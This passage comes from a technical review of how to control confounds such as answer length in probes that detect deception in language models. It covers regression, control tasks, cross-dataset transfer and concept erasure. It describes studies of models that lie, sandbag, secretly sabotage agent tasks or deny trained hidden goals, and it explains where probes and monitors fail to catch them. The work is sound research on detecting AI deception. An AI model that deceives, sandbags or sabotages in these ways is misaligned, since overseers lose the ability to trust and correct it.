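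This objection is less serious for linear probes. Hamdan and colleagues found no leakage with linear models, but they don't rule it out, and they regressed on the confound alone. The noise example above suggests that linear probes are at risk after a joint fit. Nonlinear probes need more care. Many researchers store activations in 16-bit formats that keep only two or three significant digits, and in one simulation by Hamdan and colleagues, rounding a random feature to one digit was enough to cause leakage. Whether this happens with real activations is an open question, but shuffling the activations before the regression would be an easy way to test this.

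### How much easier this is with text

Measurement error is a common weakness of confound regression. Reaction time, for example, is only a rough indicator of how difficult someone found a task. If a fifth of the variance in a measured confound is error, regression underestimates the effect of the true confound by a fifth and leaves that much of it in the data. Length avoids this problem because a computer can count the words or tokens in an answer exactly, but features such as tone or hedging are still measured with error if another model has to rate them. Even an exact word count doesn't help if the layer encodes something else, such as the number of paragraphs.

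Researchers can also generate thousands of answers, whereas *Family lexicon* had 32 names per person. More data makes the estimated slopes more accurate and provides enough answers in each length range to fit a curve. More data doesn't help when lies and honest answers hardly overlap in length, because the factor 1 − r² doesn't depend on the number of examples. In that case, the researcher has to counterbalance length by writing some short lies and long honest answers.

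Some studies of language models already use confound regression when probing for things other than honesty or deception. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) predicts from a prompt's activations whether the model's code will pass its tests. Regressing prompt length out of every activation coordinate lowered the AUROC from 0.881 to 0.842. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657, and three nonlinear classifiers given only length did no better. Any length information that remained after the regression is therefore unlikely to explain the 0.842, although other properties of the prompt might.

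The evidence is less clear in *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), which probes whether a model distinguishes plausible from specious claims about methodology. The specious claims were shorter, so the researchers removed from the activations the direction that best predicts length. This is closer to concept erasure, though regression on a known confound is also a form of erasure. The average AUROC across subject areas fell from 0.92 to 0.79. Length alone had scored 0.81 within subject areas, so remaining traces of length could still account for much of the corrected score.

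Partial correlation applies the same idea to two variables. The researcher regresses both of them on a third and correlates the residuals. For a score s, length l and correctness k, the result is

r_sl·k = (r_sl − r_sk·r_lk) / √((1 − r_sk²)(1 − r_lk²))

In a hypothetical example, score correlates at −0.16 with length and 0.5 with correctness, and length correlates at −0.3 with correctness. The partial correlation between score and length, controlling for correctness, is then about −0.01. Gabriel and Wang used partial correlation to hold correctness fixed when they compared first-token confidence with answer length.

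Their study concerns hallucination, and its score comes from the model's output probabilities instead of a probe. They held correctness fixed, which shows whether confidence depends on length. To test whether confidence predicts correctness among answers of the same length, they would have had to hold length fixed. A study of a deception probe would need to hold length fixed and test whether the probe's score predicts lying.

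No published deception-probe study appears to use fold-wise confound regression, though a thorough survey might find one. *Rift* controlled length by padding, and others have balanced their data. Fold-wise regression would suit an analysis by Asad and colleagues, who trained a probe on models judging whether a response was deceptive, then tested whether the same direction was active while the models wrote deceptive responses. They averaged the activations over each response and found that a few components dominated these averages, which made the range of results expected by chance so wide that a real effect would have been hard to detect. The first of these components tracked the response's length, so regressing out length within each fold might narrow that range. But on one of their models, changing the prompt moved the probe as much as changing the label did, and correcting for length would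 not fix that.

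## Cross-decoding and control tasks

Balancing and regression only work for confounds that the researcher can name and measure. A researcher who suspects a confound but can't identify it can instead train the probe on one kind of data and test it on another, which neuroscientists call cross-decoding. The probe can succeed on the new data only by using something both datasets share. For example, a probe that detects only role-play will fail if it is trained on role-play and tested on reports about stock trades.

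This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't identify what the two datasets share. In the notation used earlier, let a₁ and a₂ be the effects of deception on the activations in the two datasets, and b the effect of a confound. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the confound's imbalance, its average among deceptive answers minus its average among honest ones. The difference in means from the first dataset is 2a₁ + δ₁b, and the classes in the second dataset differ by 2a₂ + δ₂b. If b is perpendicular to a₁ and a₂, the probe scores deceptive answers in the second dataset above honest ones by an average of

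4a₁·a₂ + δ₁δ₂|b|²

The probe transfers if this sum is clearly positive, and either term can make it so. If the datasets share no deception signal, a₁·a₂ is zero, but the probe still transfers when lies are longer in both datasets.

A failed transfer is just as ambiguous. The two datasets may contain different kinds of deception, although *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* suggests that several kinds also share a signal of deceptive intent. Or the deception signal may be the same in both datasets, but the confound may cancel it. In the constructed example, the probe has weights of 3.2 for length and 2 for deception. If 34 percent of lies and 66 percent of honest answers in a new dataset are long, the two terms cancel and the AUROC is about 0.49, even though the model encodes deception the same way in both datasets.

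A successful transfer can rule out a confound only if that confound changed between the datasets. In *Rift*, probes reached an average AUROC of 0.933 when transferred between model families, and 0.873 when transferred between different templates for eliciting deception within a family. But every deceptive prompt asked for a lie, so these tests can't rule out that the probes detect the request. The paper acknowledges that its transfer results are partly entangled with prompt structure.

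### Transfer that should fail

A control task contains the suspected confounds but no deception, so a good deception probe should do no better than chance on it. Psychologists call this property discriminant validity.

| New deception data | Control task | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Near 0.5 | The probe uses deception, or a confound that the control task lacks |
| Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | A confound accounts for at least part of the score |
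| Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | The deception differs in kind, or the probe learned details of its training data |
| Below 0.5 | Above 0.5 | The probe uses a confound that goes with honesty in the new data |

Early brain-imaging studies of lying show why the control matters. Hakun and colleagues had three people each choose a number, then scanned them while numbers appeared on a screen. In all three, parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex responded more strongly to the chosen number when they denied having chosen it, and also when they watched the numbers without answering. Having chosen a number may make it more noticeable or easier to remember, so the stronger response is not necessarily a sign of lying.

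### A game with lies and a game without them

In *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024) provide the closest human parallel to a control task for deception probes. They scanned 40 people and analyzed data from 33, excluding seven who made the same choice in more than 90 percent of trials in at least one game.

The participant played the sender in both games. On each trial, the sender saw two ways of dividing money, such as $10 for the sender and $7 for the receiver, or the reverse. The receiver would choose between them knowing only the sender's message, not the amounts. In the deception game, the sender chose between messages such as "Option A will earn you more money than B" and its opposite, one true and one false, and was not told when to lie. In the control game, the messages had the form "I prefer that you choose option A", which the researchers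 treat as neither true nor false. The players, choices and payoffs were the same in both games.

Senders recommended the option that favored them in 54.6 percent of trials when this required a lie, and in 61.9 percent when it did not. This suggests that they were somewhat reluctant to lie, apart from any reluctance to be selfish.

For each of 33 people, Lee and colleagues averaged the scans from lies into one scan and the scans from truthful messages into another. They trained a linear predictor on 32 people and used it to tell which of the remaining person's two averaged scans came from lying, repeating this until each person had been left out once. The predictor was right for 26 people (78.8 percent). In the control game, the same predictor distinguished selfish from generous choices for 23 people (69.7 percent).

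The two results differ by only three people, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.45), though a study of this size could miss a moderate difference. On single trials, the AUROCs were 0.566 for lies and 0.554 for selfish choices. When the researchers mixed lies from one game with selfish choices from the other, the predictor could not tell them apart, although someone who saw only the 78.8 percent might have thought it detected lying.

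### Four attempts at repair

Lee and colleagues tried to remove the confound in four ways, each of which used the control game during training:

- **Region removal** drops the voxels whose activity correlates with selfish choices in the control game.
- **Relabeling** adds the control trials to the training data and labels all of them truthful.
- **Regressing out** pairs trials from the two games and removes the variation in choices that they share.
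- **Dual-goal tuning** changes the predictor's weights until it can no longer predict choices in the control game.

Dual-goal tuning starts from the predictor's weight vector b. Let X₂ contain the scans from the control game, with one row per trial and one column per voxel, and let Y₂ contain the choices, both with their averages subtracted. The vector C₂ = X₂ᵀY₂ gives each voxel's covariance with selfishness, apart from a factor of 1/n for n trials. The covariance between the predictor's score and selfishness is then b·C₂/n. To reduce it, the method subtracts a multiple of C₂ from the weights:

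b′ = b − λ · (b·C₂)/(C₂·C₂) · C₂

With λ = 1, b′ is perpendicular to C₂, so the score no longer covaries with selfishness in the data used to compute C₂. The correction may be too strong or too weak for new people, so the researchers tune λ to make the predictor perform at chance on control trials outside the training data.

The same formula works for a language model. For two classes of equal size, C₂ points in the same direction as the difference in means. In the constructed example, a control task with long and short honest answers would give a C₂ along the length coordinate. With λ = 1, the formula then changes the weights from (3.2, 2) to (0, 2), the probe we want.

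The table gives the single-trial results. The first and last columns are AUROCs, and the middle one is the correlation between the predictor's score and selfish choices in the control game.

| Predictor | Lies against truths | Correlation with selfishness | Lies against selfish choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.566 | 0.084 | Not above chance |
| Dual-goal tuning | 0.560 | −0.007 | 0.533 |

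The other three repairs either left much of the confound in place or lost accuracy on lies, and none distinguished lies from selfish choices better than chance. Relabeling fails because a predictor can put every control trial on the truthful side of its threshold and still give selfish choices higher scores than generous ones. The same problem applies to probes. Region removal fails because the same voxels carry both signals.

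These effects are very small. An AUROC of 0.533 means the corrected predictor ranks a random lie above a random selfish choice about 53 times out of 100, when guessing would give 50. If the scores are normally distributed with equal variance, the two averages are about 0.12 standard deviations apart. The result is statistically significant (p = 0.018), but the predictor is too weak to judge whether a particular statement is a lie. The study's value is in showing how to find and reduce a confound.

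The last column may also have its own confound, because lies and selfish choices come from different games in which participants read different messages. Lee and colleagues accept that the remaining signal may come from processes that only the deception game requires, such as working out whether a message is true.

Dual-goal tuning also doesn't remove each confound separately. Suppose a predictor has weights of 3 for self-interest, 1 for arousal and 2 for lying, and selfish choices in the control game raise self-interest and arousal equally. With λ = 1, the corrected weights are 1, −1 and 2. Self-interest and arousal now cancel in the control game, but the predictor would still respond to a situation that raises only self-interest.

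### Thirty cross-dataset tests

An informal experiment shows how badly probes can fail to transfer between datasets. The experimenter used three of the datasets from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' study, which cover role-play, insider trading and sandbagging. The responses were all written by Llama 3.3 70B, and the experimenter ran the same ones through five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, the experimenter trained a logistic probe on each dataset and tested it on the other two, for 30 tests in total.

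On held-out examples from the training dataset, each model's average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. On other datasets, the overall average was 0.468, which is close to chance. However, probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging scored well below chance in all five models, between 0.157 and 0.273. The other 25 tests averaged 0.52.

If the two kinds of deception were unrelated, scores would be near 0.5, not this far below it. At least one of the two terms in the formula above must therefore be negative. Format is a plausible cause, since the role-play responses are free-form dialogue and the sandbagging responses answer multiple-choice questions, but the tests did not isolate the cause. Kumar found cross-dataset AUROCs as low as 0.147 in other tests and attributes them to the geometry of the model's representations. That explanation would make the first term negative.

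Reversing the probe's sign would raise the five scores to between 0.73 and 0.84. But a developer would need labeled examples of sandbagging to know the sign was wrong, and could then train on those examples instead.

The tests are also limited because the small models did not write any of the responses. A model with 1 billion parameters has no intention to deceive when it reads another model's deliberately wrong answer, which makes the failures less surprising. Even so, probes trained and tested on sandbagging scored 0.99 to 1.00 on every model, including the smallest. The dataset probably contains an easy cue, such as the link noted earlier between a question's source and its label.

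### Does failed transfer mean there is no shared signal?

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* used the same kinds of data with Llama 3.1 8B and found a milder failure. Its role-play probe scored 0.606 on sandbagging, compared with 0.157 for the same model in the informal tests. The paper used a deeper layer and standardized the activations, and either could explain the difference. Whether a score inverts therefore depends on more than the pair of datasets.

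The researchers then asked whether any probe trained on role-play could detect sandbagging. They took the top 100 principal components of the role-play activations and added them to a probe one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the score on labeled sandbagging examples. The probe's weights were still trained only on role-play. With about 14 components, it scored 0.832 on sandbagging examples not used to select them. A probe trained directly on sandbagging, using all 100 components, scored 0.869.

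The two datasets share a signal that a linear probe can use, but the ordinary probe missed it. This is good evidence that a failed transfer doesn't show that the model represents the two kinds of deception separately. However, the researchers selected components that predicted both sets of labels, so the shared signal could be a confound present in both datasets. They also didn't test whether the model uses these components.

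The components that best separated honest from sandbagging responses did not transfer well. A probe trained on role-play data using only those components scored below 0.5 on sandbagging. This could happen if a component separates the classes in both datasets but in opposite directions. Length would do this if role-play lies were longer than honest responses and sandbagging answers were shorter.

### Instructed and spontaneous lies

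Testing probes across instructed and spontaneous deception is more informative because we know one difference between the two, the instruction to lie. A probe that detects only this instruction should score 0.5 on spontaneous deception. In Luikham's experiment, the best probe trained on instructed deception scored 0.918 on spontaneous deception, so it must detect something else as well.

In one example of instructed deception, the model operates a fleet of delivery vehicles and knows that a person had to complete a delivery by remote control. The model is instructed to deceive by fabrication, and the user asks whether the vehicle finished on its own. In one example of spontaneous deception, the model compiles safety logs for a factory and knows that a failed guard led to an injury. Reporting this would bring a stop-work order and heavy fines. Both prompts state the truth before the user asks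 about it, so a probe could succeed in both settings by detecting whether the answer matches a fact in the prompt. Detecting this may be useful, but it would not help with lies about facts the prompt doesn't mention.

The transfer also depended heavily on choices a researcher would have to make in advance. The 0.918 came from training on the last token of the prompt and testing on the response, at layer 35. In one run, the same procedure had a balanced accuracy of 0.873 at layer 35 but 0.500 at layers 20 and 25. Probes trained on spontaneous deception were more robust, with an accuracy of at least 0.82 on instructed deception at all five layers tested.

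Luikham also trained probes to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty. The table gives the percentage of each type that they classified correctly.

| Training and test data | Fabrication | Omission | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous, tested on instructed | 100.0 | 92.0 | 94.0 |
| Instructed, tested on spontaneous | 16.4 | 39.3 | 99.5 |

The instructed prompts name the type of deception to produce, so a probe can learn to distinguish the types by traces of that word. The spontaneous prompts contain no such cue. This would explain why only the probe trained on instructed data failed, though spontaneous deception may also be harder to classify.

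*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* uses a stricter comparison. It pairs a deceptive and a truthful response to the same scenario and measures how often the detector gives the deceptive one the higher score, which keeps differences between scenarios from inflating the detector's accuracy. The detector almost always ranked the pairs correctly when the deception was instructed, but performed at or near chance when it was spontaneous. This was true of both Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, whether the detector's training responses came from the model itself or from elsewhere.

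Wrong labels may explain some of these failures. In one published example, an AI that manages shipments knows that explosives passed through its checkpoint, and a religious leader asks how safe the donation shipments are. The detector gave the truthful and the deceptive response the same 9 percent probability of being a lie. But both responses praise the system's safety record and then disclose the explosives, so a perfect lie detector might also score them about equally. In another example, the "deceptive" response admits that 40 percent of the promised food never reached a refugee shelter. The scores are therefore weaker evidence that detectors miss spontaneous lies than they appear to be, at least until someone checks how many of the labels have this problem.

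A probe that transfers can still raise many false alarms. In the same study, a detector trained on Llama 3.1 8B's activations on MASK was applied to another dataset, whose responses people or other models had written. To catch 99 percent of the deceptive responses, it had to flag about half of the truthful ones.

### Concealed sabotage

*Telling FIBS* reports much better transfer. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes mostly on conversations in which a model contradicts an earlier part of the transcript, then tested them on AI agents using software tools. Each agent had an ordinary task, and some also had instructions to complete a hidden side task that the user had not asked for.

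After each step, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They scored the activations once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and used the difference. This cancels anything that affects both scores equally, such as the length of the transcript. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, two collections of sabotage tasks. The best monitors that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning scored 0.977 and 0.976.

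The strongest probes were nonlinear, but linear ones did well too. On the larger models, an average of linear probes from several layers usually came within 0.05 of the others. On Kimi K3, this averaged probe scored 0.89, while the best probes scored 0.98.

The training data contain several controls that smaller studies lack:

- **Length.** Within each source of data, the researchers divided the answers into ten ranges of length and removed examples until the share of falsehoods in each range was within 6 percentage points of the overall share. They did the same for the number of messages.
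- **Wording.** About 39,000 answers are stock phrases such as "Yes, I was being straight with you." The same phrase is true after an honest answer and false after a deceptive one, so the probe has to use the context.
- **Instructions.** Most of the false answers came from models that had been told to lie, but the researchers deleted that instruction from the transcript before the probe read it.

Some confounds remain. Models wrote all of their false replies to follow-up questions under a hidden instruction, but only some of their true ones. Gemma 3 27B and a modified version of it wrote most of these false replies. A probe could therefore learn traces of the instruction or of the writer's style. But such traces would be little help in detecting when a different model, working as an agent, begins to sabotage a task, so successful transfer to that setting rules out this explanation.

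The sabotage test also partially controls for the agent's instructions. The positive examples are the steps from the point where the agent starts the side task. The negative examples are all steps of the honest runs, plus the earlier steps of the sabotage runs, when the agent has the instructions but has not yet acted on them. A probe that only detected the instructions would flag those earlier steps too. Position could still contribute, because the positive steps always come after the negative steps from the same run, although honest runs also include late steps.

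The results for hidden goals are less decisive. Across eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, the researchers' transformer probe did about as well as a baseline that asked the model whether it had been truthful and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers. The median AUROC was 0.908 for the probe and 0.913 for the baseline.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one of the eight models to promote a fictional cloud company to business customers but to behave normally with free users. A probe flagged 94 percent of the model's denials of this goal to business customers, but only 2 percent of its denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free users, and that this persona believes it has no hidden goal. If so, the denials to free users are not lies and the probe should not flag them. If not, the probe misses nearly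 all of the lies told to free users. The probe's scores can't show which is true, because the correct labels depend on what the model believes.

Several differences could explain why these probes transferred and those in the 30 informal tests did not. The training data came from 28 sources instead of one, and the detection score kept rising as the researchers added data. The probes also used a follow-up question. Model size may also matter, since every type of probe did much worse on the smallest model in each family. No experiment has varied these differences between the two studies one at a time.

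### What a control task for a deception probe would contain

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) describes a related method that already includes a useful control. It adapts the Concealed Information Test, in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys. A model receives a multiple-choice question and instructions to hide the answer. The method takes the activation at each option's last token and scores it using the average difference between the activations for correct and incorrect options on other questions. The highest-scoring option counts as the one the model recognizes.

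The control uses questions that the model can't answer even when it tries. They have the same layout, so a method that relied only on what correct options look like should also work on them. Across eight models, the method found the hidden answer 70 to 87 percent of the time but picked the correct option for only 28 to 40 percent of the unknown questions. Guessing would give 25 percent, so partial knowledge or the appearance of the options probably contributes a little. Dingeto also describes a probe that scored 0.985 by reading the model's output, then fell to chance in a test that separated the output from what the model believed.

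This control is for knowledge, not deception. No study of language models appears to have run a matched pair of tasks like Lee and colleagues' games, so the following design is a proposal.

The model advises a user who has to choose between two phone plans. Its prompt identifies which plan is cheaper for the user and which earns more for the model's operator, and does not instruct it to lie. In the deception task, the model must reply "Plan A is cheaper for you than plan B" or the reverse. In the control task, it must reply with a command, "Choose plan A" or "Choose plan B", because a statement of preference can itself be insincere. The researcher randomizes which plan is called A, so the letter does not predict the label, and the two replies in each task have the same length.

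The model will lie in some scenarios and not in others, which could make the scenario a confound. To avoid this, the researcher can sample many replies to each prompt and keep only the prompts that produced both honest and deceptive replies. Hollinsworth and colleagues did something similar in another test, sampling up to 16 times to get an honest and a deceptive answer to the same question.

A probe trained on the deception task should separate lies from truths on that task but score near 0.5 on both selfish and generous commands. Lies and selfish commands differ in wording, so comparing their scores directly requires a correction. The researcher can subtract the average score for selfish commands from the average for lies, subtract the average for generous commands from the average for truths, and compare the two differences. If wording affects both differences equally, its effect cancels.

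Self-interest is only one suspect. Other control tasks could target the confounds described in earlier sections:

| Suspected confound | Control task | Classes the probe should not separate |
|---|---|---|
| Disobedience | True answers under a formatting instruction | Answers that follow it and answers that break it |
| Role-play | True statements | Statements made in character and as an assistant |
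| Incorrectness | Questions the model tries to answer | Honest mistakes and correct answers |
| Deception as a topic | Accurate summaries | Summaries of fraud trials and of other trials |

A score near 0.5 is convincing only if the test is large enough to detect a confound. When a probe can't distinguish two classes with n independent examples each, the standard error of its AUROC is about 1/√(6n). The 95 percent margin is therefore about ±0.08 with 100 examples per class and ±0.04 with 500. Lee and colleagues were limited to 33 people, but researchers can collect thousands of replies from a model.

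If the probe fails some of these controls, the researcher can apply dual-goal tuning to all of them at once, making the weights perpendicular to each control task's difference in means. This is safer than combining the tasks into one, which could let two confounds cancel each other. The researcher should then test the probe on new control scenarios, since the correction may fit the old ones too closely.

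Correcting for a control task also removes any part of the target that the task contains. A probe for false statements should separate honest mistakes from correct answers, so correcting for incorrectness would damage it, but a probe for lying should pass the same control because honest mistakes aren't lies. The researcher therefore has to decide what the probe should detect before choosing the control tasks.

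## Concept erasure

Confound regression needs the confound's value for every answer, including the new answers a probe scores in deployment. A program can count the words in a new answer, but it can't easily determine whether the answer is playful or whether the model is playing a role. Concept erasure needs labels only to learn a fixed transformation of the activations, which it can then apply to unlabeled examples. *LEACE* (2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure, which prevents every linear classifier from detecting a chosen variable.

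### Linear guardedness

Activations linearly guard a variable, such as length, if no linear classifier can predict it from them with a lower average loss than the best constant guess. This must hold for every convex loss, including the one that logistic regression uses. If 60 percent of answers are long, the best constant guess under that loss gives every answer a 60 percent probability of being long.

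This condition holds exactly when the covariance between the activations and the variable is zero. Let c be 1 for long answers and 0 for short ones, and let p be the share of long answers. Then

Cov(x, c) = p(1 − p) × (mean activation of long answers − mean activation of short answers)

so zero covariance means that the two groups have the same mean. The argument has two directions:

1. If the means are equal, any linear score has the same average for long and short answers. Under a convex loss, replacing all the scores in a group with their average can't increase the loss. Both groups have the same average, so the replacement is a constant guess, and no linear classifier beats the best one.
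2. If the means differ, start from the best constant guess, with every weight at zero. The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the weights is −Cov(x, c), so a small step along the covariance lowers the loss.

A linear probe for length fitted after the erasure therefore has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that this result holds by construction, so it is no evidence about new data.

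### From repeated projection to LEACE

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) is an earlier method. It trains a linear classifier to predict the confound, then removes the part of each activation that lies along the classifier's weights w:

x − (w·x)/(w·w) · w

It then trains a new classifier on the result and repeats the step until the classifier does no better than chance. Each round removes one more dimension.

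LEACE works from the covariance directly. Among all maps of the form Px + b that make the covariance with the confound zero, it chooses the one that changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance. Let μ be the mean activation, Σ the covariance matrix of the coordinates and s the vector of covariances between each coordinate and the confound. For one confound, the steps are:

1. Whiten the activations, z = Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ). Every direction now has variance 1, and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated.
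2. Find the covariance direction in these coordinates, u = Σ^(−1/2)s.
3. Project it out, z′ = z − u(u·z)/(u·u). Anything uncorrelated with the removed component stays as it was.
4. Unwhiten, r(x) = μ + Σ^(1/2)z′.

Combining the steps gives

r(x) = x − s · [sᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / (sᵀΣ⁻¹s)

The first term's covariance with the confound is s. The second term's is s × (sᵀΣ⁻¹s)/(sᵀΣ⁻¹s), which is also s, so the difference between the two terms has zero covariance with the confound. With several confounds, step 3 projects out all of their whitened covariance directions at once.

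In the constructed example, where the first coordinate encodes length and the second encodes deception, the covariance with length is (2, 0.8). The second entry is nonzero because long answers are usually lies. LEACE has to map this direction to zero, which leaves one number per answer, the second coordinate minus 0.4 times the first.

### When the confound is known

The research group EleutherAI also derived the best eraser for cases where the confound's value is known for every example, and called it Oracle LEACE. For one confound it is

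r(x) = x − [s/Var(c)] · (c − average c)

The factor s/Var(c) is the slope from an ordinary regression of each coordinate on the confound, so oracle LEACE gives the residual from that regression plus a constant that keeps the mean activation unchanged. This is optimal because the residual is the closest variable to each coordinate that is uncorrelated with the confound. If half of the answers are long, the formula moves long and short answers toward each other, each by half the difference between their means.

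A researcher who regresses activations on word count alone is thus already using the least disruptive linear eraser, at least on the data used to fit the regression. This does not apply when the regression also includes the deception label.

Ordinary LEACE can be interpreted similarly, as the residual from regressing the activations on a prediction of the confound instead of its true value. The prediction, sᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ), is the least-squares estimate of the confound from the activation, measured from the confound's average. LEACE therefore needs no confound labels at test time. This hardly matters for length, but it would help with a confound such as role-play, which people could label once in a training set but not in every conversation the probe monitors.

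The drawback is that least squares may predict length poorly on new answers. With 500 answers and 4,096 coordinates, it can usually match the training lengths perfectly even if the layer barely encodes length. He et al. calculate that when the confound is strongly encoded, the squared difference in means that remains on new data grows with the ratio of coordinates to examples.

Because Oracle LEACE's edit depends on the true label, it can leave a nonlinear trace of that label in the activations, much like the confound leakage that Hamdan and colleagues describe. In preliminary experiments, EleutherAI found that neural networks often extracted a concept better from data edited with Oracle LEACE than from the original data. Ordinary LEACE can't add information this way because it applies the same function to every activation.

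### What nonlinear classifiers can still read

Two groups can have equal means and still differ. For example, if short answers cluster on both sides of the long ones in activation space, the means can match, but a small neural network can still separate the groups.

He and colleagues measured how much information about an attribute survives erasure on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labeled with attributes such as smiling. They used four image models and 85 pairs of attributes, treating one attribute in each pair as the task and erasing the other. After LEACE, linear classifiers on new photographs recovered the erased attribute with an average AUROC of 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the image model, while small neural networks reached 0.863 to 0.903.

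A linear deception probe can't use most of this remaining information, so the limit matters less for it than for a nonlinear probe. The limit matters more when a researcher erases length inside a running model to test whether the model uses it. The later layers are nonlinear and may recover length, so unchanged behavior would not show that the model doesn't use it.

### Erasing part of the target

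Removing a variable that correlates with deception also removes some of the deception signal. Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, measured this kind of loss by erasing gender from activations on short biographies, where the task was to identify professors. They selected the biographies so that the two labels agreed in 90 percent of cases, as in the constructed example. After LEACE, the covariance between the activations and the professor label kept only 7 percent of its squared magnitude. A simpler eraser that removes the direction of covariance with gender, without whitening, kept 0.1 percent.

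Their alternative, SPLINCE (SPLICE in an early version), adds a second condition. With y as the task label, the map P has to satisfy

P·Cov(x, c) = 0 and P·Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y)

SPLINCE uses the map that changes the activations least among those that meet both conditions. No map meets both conditions if the two covariances point in the same direction, as they do when every lie is long, every honest answer is short, and nothing else distinguishes the two classes.

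When gender and profession were strongly correlated in the training biographies, SPLINCE gave better accuracy than LEACE on test biographies where the two were unrelated. But this advantage depends on how the researcher fits the final classifier. Holsteg and colleagues prove that if two erasers remove the same directions, a linear classifier retrained without a penalty on large weights makes the same predictions after either one. In their experiments, the gap between SPLINCE and LEACE disappeared as they reduced the penalty. SPLINCE enlarges the information left after erasure so that a penalized classifier can use it more easily, but it doesn't recover what was lost.

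The constructed example also shows that SPLINCE can restore a confounded direction. Before any correction, the difference in means between lies and honest answers is (3.2, 2), and most of it comes from length. SPLINCE preserves the covariance with the label, so it preserves this difference exactly. It multiplies the one number that LEACE left by about 2.8 and maps it onto the old direction. A probe that reads the transformed activations still has no linear access to length overall. But a researcher who uses the new difference in means as a steering direction, or as a probe on unedited activations, is using the original confounded vector.

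In a frozen model, later layers process the transformed activations with their old weights, so preserving the covariance doesn't guarantee unchanged behavior. Holsteg and colleagues tried to stop Llama 2 7B from relying on gender stereotypes about professions while preserving factual gender, as in "waitress". Originally, a one-unit increase in a profession's factual score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 15.7. The factor was 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLINCE, so SPLINCE protected the factual signal but also amplified it. When they edited the last nine layers, the factor rose to 78.2.

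Another approach is to separate the two variables before erasing one. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) measure how much erasing one concept reduces a classifier's ability to recover another, then train a transformation that lowers this interference. Applying it before existing erasers raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by an average of 21.89 points, while the erased concept remained about as recoverable as before. Researchers could use the same measure to check how much of the deception signal is lost when length is erased.

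### Length can remain readable within each class

Erasing length across a whole dataset does not erase it among the lies or among the honest answers. For a confound that correlates with deception, it usually can't. The overall covariance is the average covariance within the two classes plus a part that comes from the difference between the classes:

Cov(x, c) = average within-class covariance + part due to the label

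If lies are longer on average and the activations still distinguish lies from honest answers, the second part is not zero. Erasure makes the total zero, so the first part has to cancel the second. He and colleagues use this to prove that when the label and the confound are associated, no eraser can remove the confound both overall and within each class while keeping a linear signal for the label. This limit also applies to SPLINCE, which keeps that signal by design.

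In the constructed example, the number that remains after LEACE has these averages:

| | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lies | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Honest answers | −1.8 | −0.2 |

Long lies score 0.2 and long honest answers score −1.8. Nine in ten long answers are lies, so long answers average 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × (−1.8) = 0. Short answers also average 0, as guardedness requires. But among both lies and honest answers, long answers score 1.6 lower than short ones. A probe trained on these activations penalizes length, so it has trouble detecting long lies, which are the most common kind.

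He and colleagues found the same pattern in 19,237 hospital chest X-rays. The task was to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the variable to erase was whether the image showed a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. A pneumothorax appeared in 88 percent of the images with a tube and 11 percent of those without. The researchers erased this variable from the activations of RAD-DINO, an image model trained on X-rays, and tested linear classifiers and small neural networks on new patients. The table gives AUROCs. For the last two rows, the classifiers also received the correct diagnosis, and AUROC is calculated only from pairs of patients with the same diagnosis.

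| What the classifier predicts | Original | LEACE | Within-class LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube within each diagnosis, linear | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Chest tube within each diagnosis, better of the two | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

Erasing the chest tube with LEACE removed much of the linear classifier's ability to detect pneumothorax, yet the tube could still be detected among patients with the same diagnosis. Patients with a treated pneumothorax correspond to long lies, since they have both the condition and the tube. The classifier's AUROC for separating them from patients with neither fell from about 0.95 to about 0.61 after erasure. For patients with an untreated pneumothorax, it fell only from 0.886 to 0.808.

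Some of the linear score of 0.606 comes from estimation error, since the eraser was not fitted on the test patients. When the researchers fitted LEACE on the test images themselves, linear classifiers still scored 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnoses. With the within-class version, they scored 0.502 and 0.483, so the remaining difference comes from what each method is designed to erase.

The within-class version, called TC-LEACE, removes the covariance with the confound in each class separately. Fitting it requires both class and confound labels, but it can then be applied without them. It was developed for privacy, but it suits deception probes well because a good probe should give long and short lies similar scores. In the constructed example, it correctly leaves only the information in the second coordinate. It is the erasure counterpart of fitting length and deception together in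 a regression.

TC-LEACE also needs enough examples in each class that break the usual link between the class and the confound. It had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from only about 100 images of a tube without pneumothorax, and in the class without pneumothorax, linear classifiers could detect the tube slightly more easily after TC-LEACE than after LEACE. On CelebA, where most pairs of attributes were only weakly associated, TC-LEACE's advantage on the main task was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

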